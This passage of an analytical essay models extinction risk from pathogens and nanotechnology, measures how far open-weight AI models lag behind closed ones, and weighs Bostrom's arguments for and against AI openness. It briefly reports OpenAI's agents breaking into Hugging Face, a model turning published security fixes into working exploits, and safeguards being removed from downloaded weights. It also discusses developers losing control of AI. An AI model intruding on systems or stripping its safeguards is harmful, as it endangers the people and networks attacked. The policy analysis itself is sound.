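Nanotechnology could rise quickly in the ranking if someone built assemblers, but no one can make nanotechnology weapons yet. The 2008 Oxford survey implied an extinction share of 50% for these weapons. At that share, 300 capable people would create a 1.1% risk of extinction over 75 years, as much as 12,000 would create with pathogens.

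Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, but several of them are trying to build superintelligence, so each has a far larger chance of causing a disaster than one in a million. As with scientists who share a secret, the risk also grows with the number of groups. If each group had a 1% chance of losing control, going from five groups to fifty would raise the chance that at least one did from about 5% to about 39%, unless a safe system built early prevented later failures.

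### Testing the assumptions

In the model, people act independently, but several hundred scientists in one state weapons programme follow a single government's decision, so they may count as one actor. The average can also hide big differences between people. If one person in 10,000 has a yearly chance of 1% and everyone else has none, the average is still one in a million. A group of 300 would then probably contain no dangerous person, and colleagues or employers could vet its members, whereas a group of 30,000 would contain about three dangerous people and nobody would have a list of its members.

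Attackers might also imitate one another, which would make catastrophes cluster. For a given average number of catastrophes, clustering would raise the chance of having none. But it would also make two epidemics more likely to strike at once, when doctors and vaccine factories could barely cope with one.

Another assumption is that the risk stays constant. If the number of capable people grew at a steady percentage rate from 300 to 30,000 over the 75 years, the extinction risk would be about 0.6%. If there were 30,000 throughout, but the chance per person halved every ten years as vaccines and screening improved, the risk would be about 0.5%. Both figures are still above the superforecasters' estimate for AI. After publication, defenders can only try to reduce the chance that anyone succeeds, or increase the number of survivors if someone does.

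The 1.25% is probably too high for most of the people publication adds. Newcomers would mostly copy known pathogens, none of which could kill everyone. If catastrophes caused by the 29,700 additional people were a tenth as likely to end in extinction, the total risk would be about 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' figure for AI. This reasoning fails if somebody publishes the design of an organism that could kill everyone, because a copy would be as deadly as the original.

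The last column of the table drops the assumption that people learn nothing from a disaster. If the survivors of the first catastrophe prevented every later one, the extinction risk could never exceed 1.25%, however many people were capable of causing one. The survivors would have to control laboratories and materials far more tightly than anyone does now. The response to Covid suggests that tightening control could be slow, since the United States took more than six years after the pandemic began to issue its current policy on dangerous experiments. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be much harder to ignore, but it would also weaken the governments that had to respond and show imitators that the method works.

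### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The number of people with access to advanced AI depends partly on how soon open-weight models match closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of this lag. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published another in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The July figure in the table comes from the institute, and the others come from Epoch.

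| What the tests measured | Published | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyberattack skills | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyberattack skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when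 it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

The lag shows no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk from its 2025 level of 6–10 months, while Epoch's figure for general capability rose from 3 months to 4.

The true lag may be longer than the table suggests, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. The measurements also start from the closed model's public release, and companies may use a model internally before then. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarises an Axios report from November 2026, says that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

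AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, but what they can do in half a year depends on the threat. Software companies can repair many weaknesses in that time, while few countries could stockpile enough respirators. One safeguard in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and epidemics was to keep the most capable models proprietary. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in cyber skills, this safeguard delays the spread of each new ability by about six months. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber tests.

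Once the lag ends, nobody can restore the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the model's defences, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because other people can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors.

### Holding a model back

Some developers have started to hold models back. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

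DeepSeek became well known by letting people download its models, but it may keep future models off public download if it cannot show a margin of safety against serious risks. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes this policy, which the company published on 3 December. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

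DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model through its own website and whether to publish the weights. Before publishing weights, it plans to test the model with the website's safeguards switched off, since people who download a model can run it without those safeguards. It has not said that it will withhold any particular model.

An unreleased AI model, unlike an unpublished paper, may still do harm, because its developer can go on using it. The Axios report links unreleased models to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Restricted release therefore does more to prevent misuse by outsiders than to prevent loss of control. It could reduce AI's contribution to the risk from engineered pathogens while leaving much of the risk from AI itself in place.

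It also fails if somebody steals the weights and publishes them.

Developers can share a dangerous discovery with defenders first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that several AI companies told the American government about discoveries affecting the security of some current encryption. Officials said on 2 December that these posed no immediate, widespread threat, but the National Security Agency still urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Attackers will also have learned from the announcement that there is something to look for, but officials could hardly have asked so many people to replace their encryption without giving a reason.

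### The case for openness

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He may be right, but he has an interest in the argument because his company's business is distributing open models.

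Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. An example that Epoch published in October supports him. GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face had used, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Defenders would probably be even slower in biology, because every dose of a vaccine has to be made and delivered, while copying a software fix costs almost nothing.

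Openness also allows more scrutiny. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to a model's weights. Bostrom thought outsiders might help more with safety research than with capability research. Developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and a developer gains relatively little by paying for it alone.

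Many supporters of openness worry most about concentrated power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people justifiably fear concentrating the power to create artificial general intelligence and determine its values. Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage depends on computing power, which many governments and companies own. But he also thought openness could help a small group take the lead if only one final insight were missing, because the group could add that insight to everyone else's published work.

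The argument about power is more relevant to existential risk than to extinction risk, because a small group that took permanent control of the world would presumably keep itself alive.

Another argument is commercial. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that developers around the world now usually start with Chinese open-weight models, so American restraint alone would not keep such models off the market. It proposes that American companies get legal protection for cooperating on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The institute concedes that few models may be both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

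Bostrom's main objection to openness in AI is that it makes the race closer, which removes the leader's chance to pause. Suppose a developer has a working superintelligence but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. If rivals are two years behind, the developer can wait. If they are close, it may lose its lead to someone less careful, and having more rivals makes it more likely that one would go ahead without safeguards. On Epoch's figures, open models are about four months behind in general capability, less than the six months in Bostrom's example. They might fall further behind if the leaders stopped releasing models that others could learn from. But other closed developers could be even closer to the leader, so keeping weights secret would not guarantee it enough time.

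Close competition would also discourage any safety measure that makes a system less useful. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

Bostrom doubted that having many AI systems would make the world safer, as some people hope, by allowing the others to restrain any one that went wrong. He pointed out that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Open development might also lead many groups to build on the same code, so their systems could share the same flaw.

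He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good and openness about a developer's goals was generally welcome. He worried more about publishing code and scientific methods, but mainly close to the arrival of superintelligence, since anything published long before then would have spread anyway. A developer could therefore be open early and secretive later, but a promise of openness that the developer can withdraw will not reassure anyone who fears a monopoly.

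### What secrecy does to the evidence

The 1.25% in the model comes from the part of the XPT that forecasters examined least. The organisers left the risks of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because, as Hadshar notes, their funders were concerned about information hazards. Williams reports that participants answered questions about these risks only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Teams did discuss the risk of extinction from AI and wrote down their arguments.

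The missing reasons would have helped to explain why the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from pathogens differed by a factor of more than 80, even though the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular routes to a biological disaster, such as laboratory escapes and attacks with biological weapons. Williams suggests that at least one group may not have connected its overall estimate to its estimates for the separate routes. Alternatively, the experts may have had in mind a route that nobody asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose.

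Discussion would have let outsiders judge the arguments, though it might not have brought the groups closer, since months of it did little to settle their disagreement about AI. The organisers' caution was reasonable, because the tournament offered prizes for persuasive reasoning, and a persuasive account of how a pathogen could kill everyone would have been dangerous to publish. They could perhaps have collected written reasons and shown them only to approved readers, as IBBIS now does with sensitive data on pathogens.
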